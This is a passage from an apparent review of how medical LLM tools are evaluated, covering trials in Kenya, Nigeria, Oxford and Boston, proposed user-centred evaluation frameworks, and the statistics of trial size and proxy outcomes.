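The tool prevents a quarter of failures at each clinic but looks harmful when the clinics' figures are combined. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it occurs here because most patients in the tool group came from the clinic where treatment fails more often.

The adjusted odds ratio largely avoids the problem because the statistical model allows each clinic and each officer to have a different failure rate. This prevents one officer with many patients and an unusual number of failures from dominating the result. The adjusted figure is the better measure of whether the tool helps, and it was the trial's main analysis, not one added later. The estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, although the estimates for single clinics are very uncertain.

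This reversal is still a reason for caution. With fewer than 200 failures in total, the direction of the result depends on how well the statistical model adjusts for differences between clinics and officers.

### "No significant effect" and "no effect"

The trial's main result isn't statistically significant, but the tool may still have made a difference. The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with a tool that lowers the odds of failure by 45%, leaves them unchanged or raises them by 8%. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more for every 1,000 people treated.

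To show that a tool has no worthwhile effect, researchers must decide the smallest benefit that would matter, then obtain an interval narrow enough to exclude it. If Penda considered 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients worth the tool's cost of 4 cents per patient, the trial couldn't rule out a worthwhile benefit, because 5 per 1,000 is its best estimate. The team had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and a benefit that large is at the edge of its interval.

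The earlier study found 13% fewer treatment errors. If treatment failures fell in the same proportion, they would go from 2.0% to about 1.7%, or roughly 3 fewer per 1,000 patients. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because some patients get worse even after correct treatment. The trial was too small to have much chance of detecting such a difference, so the two Kenyan studies don't contradict each other. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting it would take about 139,000 people.

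People can also make the opposite mistake of treating a non-significant difference as a real effect. Michigan Public, for example, reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant because there were so few failures to begin with. That wording makes the lack of significance sound like a technicality. Having few failures does make a real effect hard to detect, but it also makes it easy for chance to produce a 23% decrease, so the trial doesn't show whether the decrease was a real effect or chance.

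The trial's abstract describes LLM assistance as safe, and the reviewers traced none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. Fourteen patients died or went into hospital in the tool group and 17 in the comparison group, but the confidence interval for that comparison runs from 0.30 to 1.94. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that they can't rule out rare harms.

Several features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to one another, and many in the control group had probably used the first version of AI Consult. Penda also audits its clinics regularly, which leaves less room for improvement than a poorer clinic might have. Follow-up lasted only 14 days. If Njeri had sent home the baby with the heart defect, his cold might have cleared up within two weeks, and his treatment would have been counted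 as a success.

### Physicians who had seen the patients

The Kenyan reviewers judged diagnoses and plans from written records. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judgments agree with those of a doctor who has examined the patient. The study involved 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, a city in northern Nigeria, in the first half of 2025. These workers have a three-year diploma and are normally supervised by a nurse or doctor.

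Each of the 660 patients first saw a health worker, who wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. An LLM commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it. The patient next saw a physician at the clinic, who examined them from scratch and provided the treatment, so neither version of the worker's plan affected the patient's care. The physician later rated the plans from before and after the LLM's comments without being told which was which. These ratings cover about 450 of the patients because a software fault had spoiled the random order of the plans in the first weeks.

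The health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the comments, and in 95% of cases they said the LLM had helped them provide better care.

The physicians at the clinics found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the LLM's comments lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from about 4 points fewer to 2 points more. This result is also not significant, but unlike the Kenyan one, it is precise enough to rule out more than a small improvement on this measure. There were minor gains, such as a fall from 38% to 36% in the share of plans that left out a necessary drug, but the number of tests that the physicians considered useless rose by about a quarter.

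Three academic physicians from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano then reviewed 59 of the cases on paper, with two reviewers per case. They could read the clinic physician's notes and the test results, but they never met the patients. The table compares their estimated ratings with those of the clinic physicians for the same 59 patients.

| | Academic reviewers | Clinic physicians |
|---|---|---|
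| Plans with an error, before and after the LLM's comments | 63% → 48% | 93% → 90% |
| Plans that risked long-term harm, before and after | 20% → 12% | 47% → 41% |
| Judged the original plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Judged the revised plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |

The academic reviewers clearly preferred the revised plans, but the clinic physicians had no clear preference. The team chose these 59 cases because the clinic physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently, so the percentages don't apply to patients in general. Because there were so few patients, the clinic physicians' ratings are also compatible with a moderate improvement. But both groups judged the same plans, so the choice of patients can't explain why they disagreed.

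The team also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms, so that it could judge whom the health workers should have tested without relying on anyone's opinion. After the LLM's comments, workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and one of each was positive. Workers still missed nearly all the anaemia cases, which made up about 10% of the patients assessed for anaemia. Treatment for the three conditions didn't become measurably more accurate.

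### How a proxy outcome can mislead

A clinic manager who saw only the health workers' opinions and the academic reviews would probably have bought the LLM, but the clinic physicians' ratings and the laboratory results gave little reason to buy it. An expert's rating of a written plan is a proxy for good care. It is especially risky for evaluating LLMs because they work directly on the text that the expert rates, and can make a plan look more thorough without making it fit the patient better.

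The academic reviewers may still have been right. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more treatment. The reviewers had more training and may have had a better idea of the long-term risks. The physicians at the clinic had talked to the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking the drugs, or thought that the treatment did nothing for the complaint that had brought them in. Nobody followed the patients to find out who was right, and the laboratory tests didn't measure blood pressure. The study shows that two reasonable proxies can lead to opposite conclusions, so a good result on one isn't enough.

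Abaluck and colleagues also examined why the comments helped so little. They had GPT-5 compare each recommendation with the clinic physician's own plan. The LLM made 3.8 recommendations per patient, of which 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those they followed brought the plans closer. Hospitals often rely on professionals to filter out an AI's mistakes, but these workers were barely better than chance at telling good advice from bad, much like the members of the public in Oxford.

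Poor notes explain only part of the problem. The LLM's advice on laboratory tests improved when the team gave it the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

Researchers distinguish the process of care, which is what clinicians do, such as ordering tests and writing notes, from the outcome, which is what happens to the patient. The usual defence of process measures is that outcomes are rare, slow to appear and affected by many other things. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that better documentation and decisions may eventually improve health. This argument is sound when other research has already shown that the process leads to the outcome, as with giving the right drug for malaria.

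It is much weaker for general ratings of quality. At Penda, reviewers found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet treatment failed in only about 2% of patients in the trial a few weeks later. Most of what the reviewers called errors evidently did no harm that showed within two weeks. A tool that removed many such errors could leave patients no healthier, yet have a lower error count than one that did a great deal of good by removing a few dangerous errors.

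The Nigerian result is also a reason to give less weight to the first Penda study, since that study's error rates came from reviewers reading records. It doesn't refute the study, because Penda had spent months adapting its tool to local guidelines and persuading clinicians to use it, whereas the health workers in Kano were introduced to theirs during a short rotation.

### A clinic study without a comparison group

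In all of these studies the AI advised a professional, but Google's AMIE can also interview patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. It asked about their symptoms, gave them a summary to correct, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. One hundred patients finished the chat, and 98 of them attended their appointment.

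Eight weeks later, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three in 75% of cases and first in 56%. Near matches counted as correct.

This part of the study needs no comparison group, because it checks AMIE's suggestions against the final diagnosis in the medical record. It is useful evidence for the second premise, that a model's competence holds in real wording, since these patients described their own illnesses. But the record is not independent of AMIE. For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the final diagnosis was a doctor's judgment, and many of the doctors had read AMIE's suggestions before making it. If a doctor adopted a wrong suggestion and the patient recovered anyway, the study would have counted AMIE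 as correct.

Eight physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' doctors, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but with only 98 patients, this doesn't prove that the two were equally good. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The comparison was uneven because the doctors could examine the patients, which AMIE couldn't, and could also draw on AMIE's transcripts.

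A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, ready to stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger or distress. None of the 100 chats had to be stopped. The physician stepped in with a comment in three, including once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care and once because AMIE had referred to a past operation as a future one. The true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%, which would be a lot of people in a service with thousands of users. The patients were also at lower risk than the general public. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints, and everyone needed a laptop or desktop computer.

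A study like this can show that a system works in a real clinic, that patients will use it and that serious problems aren't very common under supervision, but not that anyone was better off. Doctors who had read the transcript gave 44 survey responses. They called it helpful for preparing for the visit in 75% of these, and in 57% they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Without similar patients who had no chat, we can't tell whether those changes led to better care, or whether the doctors would have reached the same diagnoses just as quickly by asking the questions themselves.

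Brodeur and colleagues present their work as a feasibility test. They cite an earlier study of patients who talked to an LLM before seeing a specialist. Consultations in that study became more efficient and care seemed better coordinated, but these are again measures of process. A trial could test the fourth premise directly by randomly assigning patients to chat with AMIE or go straight to their appointment, then comparing how soon they recovered.

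## Proposals to measure what the user gains

The teams behind the trials in Oxford, Nairobi and Kano each had to decide what to count as a benefit, for whom and compared with what. Several groups have proposed general rules for such decisions. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) contains the most detailed rules for measuring what a user gains. Its framework is called SCU-GenEval, where SCU stands for "stakeholder-centered utility" and a stakeholder is anyone the system affects.

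### Three faults in current testing

Mondal and Bhardwaj collected more than twenty cases from education, software engineering, healthcare and law in which a system did well on its usual measure but badly in use. They trace these failures to three faults in how people test AI.

One fault is relying on a poor proxy for the goal. For example, some software picked US patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. But people with poor access to care cost less to treat even when they are just as ill. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

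Another fault is to treat a short-term result as evidence of lasting ability. Mental-health chatbots have reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but evidence of longer-term benefit is weak and mixed.

Testers also report averages that hide what happens to particular groups. Teaching software that adapts to each student can raise average scores while helping weaker students much less than stronger ones. Mondal and Bhardwaj consider this the biggest problem in healthcare, where a system may work well overall but fail in some hospitals or for some groups of patients.

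They describe the gap between benchmarks and usefulness as systematic, but they looked for examples of failure, so their cases can't show how common the gap is. Some cases also have little to do with generative AI, such as false alarms from heart monitors in intensive care. The list is more useful as a set of mistakes to check for.

### Utility as a difference

Mondal and Bhardwaj write utility as a difference:

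U = C_after − C_before

C stands for capability and is a vector, here a list of measurements. For the woman with the clot in her lung, the list might include her chance of choosing the right level of care, her chance of thinking of a clot, and how well her confidence matches her accuracy. Subtracting one list from the other, item by item, gives her gains and losses. The quality of the chatbot's reply counts only through its effect on her.

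The "before" state depends on whether researchers want to measure immediate help or lasting change. For immediate help, they compare what people can do with the chatbot to what they could do at the same moment without it. For lasting change, they test people without the chatbot, once before they start using it and again after a period of use. The two measures can give opposite results. Someone who asks a chatbot about every symptom might make better decisions with it but, a year later, make worse decisions without it than they did before they started.

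A comparison over time doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect by itself. The woman might judge chest pain better after a year simply because she has had a clot. Researchers therefore also need people who didn't use the chatbot over the same period:

lasting effect = change in users − change in non-users

Even for immediate help, nobody can observe the same person facing an illness for the first time both with and without a chatbot, so in practice utility is the difference between the average results of a group that uses one and a group that doesn't.

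### The Oxford results in the formula

In the Oxford trial, the control group can serve as the "before" state. The table uses 43% for the right level of care in both groups because the trial found no significant difference between them. The control group's 47% for naming a condition is estimated from the odds ratio.

| Measurement | With a chatbot | Control group | Utility | Models alone, minus control group |
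|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right level of care | 43% | 43% | about 0 | +13 points |
| Named a relevant condition | about 33% | about 47% | about −14 points | +48 points |

The last column is what a developer might have expected from testing the models alone, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases.

Bean and colleagues also counted how many relevant conditions each participant named. The control group averaged about 0.61 per case, compared with 0.48 for users of GPT-4o, 0.45 for Llama 3 and 0.39 for Command R+. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in the largest share of its conversations, yet its users named the fewest. The three models' confidence intervals overlap, so their order is uncertain, but all three intervals are below the control group's.

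Most of the control group used search engines or health websites, so the trial measured what a chatbot adds to the methods people already have. The chatbot users might have done better in a comparison with people who had no help at all. But the comparison with usual methods is more relevant to a health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot, because patients will have search engines either way.

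### How weights change a summary score

A buyer who has to choose between two chatbots may want one number for each. Mondal and Bhardwaj allow for a weighted sum:

summary = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

where the weights, w, reflect how much each measurement matters to the people concerned. If the two Oxford measurements count equally, the summary is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−14) = −7 points. If choosing the right care gets 90% of the weight, it is only −1.4. No choice of positive weights makes it better than zero.

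In the German trial of symptom advice, the weights can change the sign. ChatGPT's advice raised the share of correct decisions by 22.7 points in emergencies and lowered it by 8.2 points in cases that people could treat at home. With equal weights, these two results give a summary of about +7 points. With 10% of the weight on emergencies, the summary is about −5. It is zero when emergencies get about 27% of the weight. (The gain in emergencies could be due to chance.)

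An overall result depends on weights even when evaluators don't state them. The trial's overall result for ChatGPT, a fall of 0.6 points, weighted each kind of case by its share of the decisions in the study. Mondal and Bhardwaj warn that "aggregation is itself a form of concealment," so they want evaluators to publish the full list.

### The four stages of SCU-GenEval

Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate their method with an imaginary company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. Results on the usual benchmarks support adopting it. In the invented results, senior engineers gain 0.4 on the summary score, junior engineers lose 0.3, and security review loses 0.5. The table applies the same four stages to a symptom chatbot.

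| Stage | What evaluators do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People and goals | List whom the system affects and what they want | Patients want the right care in time, and GPs want fewer unnecessary appointments |
| 2. Measurements | Choose a measure for each goal and justify it | The share of patients who choose the right level of care |
| 3. Mechanisms | Predict how using the system could change people's abilities | Patients may believe a wrong answer because it sounds confident |
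| 4. Utility | Measure the gains and losses, and check the predictions | Compare patients alone, the chatbot alone and patients with the chatbot |

The fourth stage also includes following people over time, reporting results separately for different groups and keeping records that let outsiders recalculate the results. Evaluators would register their plan before deployment so they can't switch to a more flattering measure later.

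SCU-GenEval differs from the staged evaluation that Raman and colleagues proposed mainly in the order of its stages. Their procedure starts with a benchmark and tests the assumptions behind it, whereas SCU-GenEval starts with the people affected and may not need a benchmark.

### From a vague concept to a number

Choosing a measure is harder than the table makes it look, because people mean different things by words such as "safe". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend a method from the social sciences, where researchers have spent more than fifty years measuring contested ideas such as democracy. It separates four levels, shown here for advice about urgency:

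1. The background concept is everything people might mean by good advice about urgency.
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition, such as "after reading the advice, the patient chooses the level of care that doctors consider best".
3. The instrument is the set of cases, answer options and scoring rules.
4. The measurement is the resulting number, such as 43%.

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from the first level to the third. People then argue about the test when they really disagree about the definition. In the Oxford trial, for instance, going to the emergency department counted as an error if the right answer was to call an ambulance. Whether it should count is a question about the definition, which patients and GPs can help answer without knowing any statistics. The test of ChatGPT Health had no option for "today", a fault in the instrument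 that the researchers could have fixed without changing what they meant by good advice.

The method also includes seven checks of whether a measure is valid, including predictive validity. Discriminant validity means that the measure doesn't mainly reflect something else, so a score for medical quality fails if it mostly rewards long answers. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measure. If developers were judged only on how many emergencies their chatbot missed, they could get a perfect score by having it send everyone to hospital.

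Wallach and colleagues oppose applying tests designed for people, such as competency exams, unchanged to AI. Their method also covers more than the quality of a model's output. An earlier version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), includes the possibility of helping a user complete a task among the concepts to measure. The method could therefore supply the definitions that SCU-GenEval needs in its second stage.

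### Separate abilities behind a model's score

Sun and colleagues' construct-oriented evaluation starts from the model instead of the user. Testers measure the abilities that explain a model's performance across many tasks. They can find these abilities with factor analysis, a statistical method for identifying groups of tasks on which the same models tend to do well. In an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues, three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in language models' scores on 27 tasks. The researchers interpreted the factors as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

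Experts can also choose in advance which abilities to test. To test how well Google's AMIE communicates, researchers drew up criteria based partly on the practical exam for UK doctors, and had patient actors and specialists rate its conversations. Sun and colleagues suggest testing empathy, which a multiple-choice exam can't do, by having a chatbot talk to an actor playing someone who has just received tragic news.

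They also recommend item response theory, which relates a model's chance of answering a question to its ability and the question's difficulty. In the simplest version,

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 88% when ability is two units higher, and 98% when it is four units higher. Testers could therefore use the formula to choose questions that are hard enough to separate the models.

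A profile of abilities is meant to predict how a model will do on untested tasks. A hospital could then accept the output when success is almost certain, reject it when failure is likely and have a doctor check the cases in between. Sun and colleagues don't demonstrate predictions that accurate. Factor analysis is also poor at finding weaknesses that all models share, because it relies on differences between them. None of the nine models in the main MedHELM comparison scored above 35% on calculations from patient notes, so that task would reveal little about how their abilities differ. Sun and colleagues also warn that abilities defined for people may not fit AI.

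Even an accurate profile would describe only the chatbot. It could help explain why users gain or lose, for example because the model is bad at asking questions, but researchers would still have to measure the gain.

### Local conditions and patients' choices

Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) focus more on where an evaluation takes place and who controls it. Their *PLOS Digital Health* article, *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, sets out five principles: evaluation should be Local, Task-specific, Agile, Reflective and Community-partnered.

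Local testing means testing a system on the patients and equipment it will be used with. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, its AUROC was 0.63, far below the advertised figure. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models, only 61% checked accuracy on their own patients.

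"Task-specific" means testing the job the system will do. "Agile" means repeating the tests, since patients and treatments change. In one study of 1.83 million records, four models became gradually less accurate over two and a half years. "Reflective" means that evaluators write down whose interests their measures serve. "Community-partnered" means that patients share in the decisions, including whether to use the system. A review of 10,880 publications on healthcare AI found only 21 that reported any community involvement.

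Bielick and colleagues illustrate the principles with an AI that helps read medical scans at two imaginary hospitals. At a wealthy teaching hospital, specialists would use it as a second reader, so evaluators would check whether it saves them time without lowering quality. At a community hospital with mostly uninsured patients, general radiologists would rely on it with no specialist nearby, so evaluators would test it on lower-quality images and check whether patients get results sooner and pay for fewer unnecessary scans. A community board could veto its use.

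The principles don't include a scoring rule, so two teams could follow all five and still disagree about whether to buy the same system. They are useful mainly because they make the setting and the patients' priorities part of the evaluation from the start. The next table shows what each proposal might have added to the Oxford trial.

| Proposal | Possible addition |
|---|---|
| SCU-GenEval | Test participants again without a chatbot after months of use, and report results by health literacy |
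| Wallach and colleagues | Agree with patients and GPs on what counts as a wrong level of care before writing the answer key |
| Sun and colleagues | Measure separately how well each model asks questions, explains and recognises danger |
| Bielick and colleagues | Run the trial in the area where a health service plans to offer the chatbot, with local patients helping to choose the outcomes |

### When people want different things

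Patients may want a more cautious chatbot than an overcrowded emergency department does. Listing the stakeholders reveals this conflict but doesn't resolve it. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that a system can also affect people who never use it, such as patients whose doctor uses an LLM to take notes. They know of no formula for deciding which stakeholders should come first.

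Views about whose interests an evaluation should consider can also change. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of car safety, which in Europe came to include pedestrians and cyclists. A test designed only around drivers would not have measured the safety of either group.

Mondal and Bhardwaj answer the charge that their method is too subjective by arguing that every benchmark already involves a choice of goals, usually unstated, and that registering the choice in advance lets others challenge it. This is a good reply, but it leaves open what a hospital should do when patients and managers have read the plan and still disagree. The evaluators can at least publish separate results for each group and leave the trade-off to whoever is accountable for the decision.

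### Effects that take months to appear

If people stop practising a skill because a chatbot does it for them, the loss may not show for months. Ziems and colleagues list over-reliance and loss of skill among the important open questions about LLM users. Weidinger and colleagues think researchers need more long-term studies to understand the risks of prolonged use. The 14-day follow-up in the Nairobi trial was too short to show whether clinical officers became worse at diagnosing patients without the tool.

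Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using simulated users to predict such changes within days. In their coding example, a simulator forecasts a 23% drop in junior engineers' unassisted skill, but both the company and the figure are invented. They accept that a simulator may share the blind spots of the system it tests, and would use one only after checking it against data from real deployments. For loss of skill, those data have to come from a long study, so simulators could make later studies faster but can't replace the first one.

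### What users' ratings miss

Asking users whether a chatbot helped them is much quicker than measuring their decisions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) compared laypeople's ratings of chatbot answers with doctors' ratings. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 30 questions posted on a Reddit forum for medical advice. Ten laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5 for how trustworthy, easy to understand and easy to act on they were. Five doctors rated accuracy, completeness, urgency, logical consistency and potential harm. Neither group knew which model had written which answer.

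The lay participants gave all three models similarly good ratings. The physicians saw clear differences, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and urgency and lowest for potential harm. A company that relied on the lay ratings would have had little reason to prefer one model over another. Lay participants also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete, so choosing answers for readability alone could have favoured medically worse ones.

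The study was small, and its lay participants were mostly young Europeans. The two groups rated different qualities. Three answers can be equally easy to understand without being equally accurate, so the results don't prove that the lay participants overlooked errors. Afolabi and colleagues also limited the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its rating for completeness.

Other research on lay judgement is mixed. Participants in *But it sounded confident*, a study of responses to chatbot advice, generally trusted accurate advice and often recognised inaccurate advice. Accuracy affected their trust more than a confident tone did. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a summary of earlier studies, however, reports that users often accept incomplete or misleading explanations. People may be able to spot some bad advice but unable to rank several plausible answers.

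Ratings are still the right measure for some goals, such as whether an explanation was clear or reassuring, because only the patient can judge that. They were a misleading measure of decisions in both Oxford and Kano, where users thought more highly of the LLMs than the results justified.

### How much use the frameworks have had

No completed evaluation seems to have applied SCU-GenEval, which dates from May 2026. Mondal and Bhardwaj use its questions to look back at Epic's sepsis model, such as whether the model's alerts identified patients whom doctors weren't already treating. This gives them a plan for diagnosing a failure, but not a new measurement of utility. Bielick and colleagues say that their principles describe "an aspiration rather than a reality". The main examples of construct-oriented evaluation are older studies that Sun and colleagues cite as ones to follow.

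The individual methods in SCU-GenEval are better established than the proposal as a whole. Mondal and Bhardwaj acknowledge that researchers who study how people use machines have long judged systems by their effects on people. The Oxford trial was under way more than a year before SCU-GenEval appeared, and it included much of SCU-GenEval's fourth stage. In that trial, Bean and colleagues registered their plan in advance and tested people and models separately and together, but they didn't follow participants over time.

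Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026 and found that only 2.5% had a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Of all the publications, 84 were randomised trials. Among publications about whether benchmarks are valid, only 0.7% had one of the three designs. So far, the case for the proposed frameworks for measuring what users gain rests on argument and on trials designed without them. Nobody has tested whether a team that follows one makes a better decision about a chatbot than a team that simply runs a good trial.

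## What tests with people cost, and what benchmarks remain good for

A good trial takes months and may need thousands of patients. Its result may not apply in another country or to next year's model. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in a day without putting anyone at risk. These are reasons to keep using benchmarks, even though the trials in Oxford and Nairobi revealed problems that exam scores did not.

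### Delay and model turnover

By the time a journal had accepted or published each of these trials, newer models had overtaken the ones it tested.

| | Oxford trial | Kenyan trial |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 21 August to 14 October 2024 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
| Models | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | GPT-4o |
| Sent to the journal | 4 May 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| Accepted | 22 October 2025 | 2 June 2026 |
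| Published | 9 February 2026 | Summer 2026 |
| Leading models around then | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The last row lists models that other researchers were testing as leading models at about the same time. They come from Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera's (2026) March retest of ChatGPT Health's triage cases and from *PSEBench* (2026), a benchmark released in June.

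The Oxford trial took nearly 18 months from its first participant to publication, but collecting the data took only eight weeks of that. The team spent almost seven months preparing the paper, and the journal took another nine. A company testing its own chatbot wouldn't have to wait for a journal, and neither would a regulator with access to the data.

Tests without people are still much faster. Ramaswamy and colleagues began testing ChatGPT Health on 9 January 2026. By March, the Macquarie team had responded with 2,125 trials of five other models.

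### When a result about an old model still matters

Agweyu and colleagues call their Kenyan results "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability", because newer models will probably reason better. How far an old result still applies to newer models depends on what caused it.

Some causes lie in how clinicians use the tools. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers fully followed only about a fifth of the tool's red alerts, although reviewers considered most of the alerts sound. Kucharski describes a separate analysis of almost 1,500 patient visits in Kenyan clinics, in which 99% of an AI tool's recommendations agreed with local guidelines, but clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for editing their notes. When they did act, they were more likely to adopt a harmful recommendation than a beneficial one. A more accurate model would leave most of that problem in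 place, so these findings should stay relevant as models improve.

Adam Mahdi explained the Oxford results similarly, telling Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". If he is right, the results should also hold for newer models with more knowledge. But the model itself caused some of the failures. GPT-4o told a participant with signs of a brain haemorrhage to rest in a dark room, and a newer model might not make that mistake.

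Many failures have both kinds of cause. Leaving out a symptom does less harm if the chatbot asks about it, as Google's interviewing chatbots did. This sort of behaviour can change a lot between versions of a model. *PSEBench* tests whether LLMs can sort reports of patient safety incidents, including whether they pass ambiguous cases on for further review. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were both good at reaching the right verdict, but GPT-5 scored 12.8% on escalating ambiguous cases, while GPT-5.5 scored 79.7%. A trial of a tool running on GPT-5 could therefore have been badly misleading about the same tool running on GPT-5.5.

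After a trial, researchers can identify the behaviour that caused a failure, such as giving advice before asking questions, and use a benchmark to test each new model for it. If the behaviour hasn't changed, the trial's result probably still applies, but otherwise someone needs to repeat the trial.

### The number of people a trial needs

Repeating the Oxford trial would be fairly cheap. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. Testing one new chatbot against a new control group, with both groups the same size as those in the original trial, would cost about £1,500 in participant fees. The researchers' and doctors' time would cost more than that, but the written cases and the answer key already exist.

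Trials that measure patients' health are far more expensive, mainly because treatment seldom fails in primary care. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. The 7.85 comes from two conventions, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the trial's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%,

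n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Right level of care rises from 43% to 53% | about 390 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to 1.0% | about 2,300 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to 1.5% | about 10,800 |

Halving the benefit a trial is meant to detect means the trial must be more than four times as large, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference.

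These figures assume that each person's result is independent of the others. The Kenyan trial randomly assigned the tool to clinical officers, and patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than 90 patients who each see a different officer. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per officer and multiplied the sample size by 1.5 to allow for this. They also expected to lose touch with 10% of patients. On the same assumptions, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 18,000 patients per group, or 36,000 in total, and about 400 clinical officers. The trial had 103 officers and analysed about 4,700 patients per group, which gave it roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting such a fall.

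Keeping the same officers and enrolling more of their patients wouldn't solve the problem. The multiplier grows with the number of patients per officer, m:

multiplier = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ (rho) measures how similar one officer's patients are to each other. A multiplier of 1.5 at 90 patients per officer implies a ρ of about 0.0056. With about 52 officers in a group, one more patient per officer adds about 52 people to the group but raises the number needed by about 60 (10,800 × 0.0056). Running the trial longer would therefore never make it large enough. Penda would have to recruit many more officers, probably from other clinic networks.

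Deaths and hospital admissions are the clearest measures of harm, but they are even rarer. Simulations for the Kenyan team suggested that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial. Agweyu and colleagues say the choice of main outcome is still an open question for a tool that advises on everything from rashes to high blood pressure. Measuring outcomes for one disease would miss most of what the tool does, but covering everything would require an enormous trial.

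Low success rates also limited what a trial outside medicine could show. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 novices who did eight weeks of laboratory work, half with access to leading LLMs and the rest with only the internet. Models do well on biology benchmarks, but access to them did not significantly change how many novices completed a core set of tasks. Only nine people completed the set, so the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect. Participants with LLMs did tend to get further through the steps.

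### Results in other clinics and countries

The results of even a large trial may not apply to clinics elsewhere. All the patients in the Kenyan trial attended clinics in one private network, Penda, in and around Nairobi. Agweyu and colleagues think the tool might do more good in clinics with lower standards than Penda's. But it might do less good there, for example if staff write sparser notes for the model or can't get the tests it recommends. In Kano, LLM advice barely changed the share of plans with an error, but the tool, the staff and the measures all differed from Penda's, so we can't attribute the difference in results to the country.

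The same system can even help in one place and do harm in another. Mikkelsen, in *Deployment-Specific Benefit and Harm in Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, sets out to calculate the threshold at which such a system becomes worth using. In the simplest case, it helps one kind of patient and harms another:

share of patients who must be of the first kind = harm ÷ (gain + harm)

For ChatGPT's advice in the German trial, emergencies would have to make up about 27% of cases, if the gain in emergencies was real. A service may therefore be able to apply the results of a foreign trial by counting how many of each kind of case it sees, which is much cheaper than repeating the trial. This works only if the service knows which characteristic of its patients matters and can record it.

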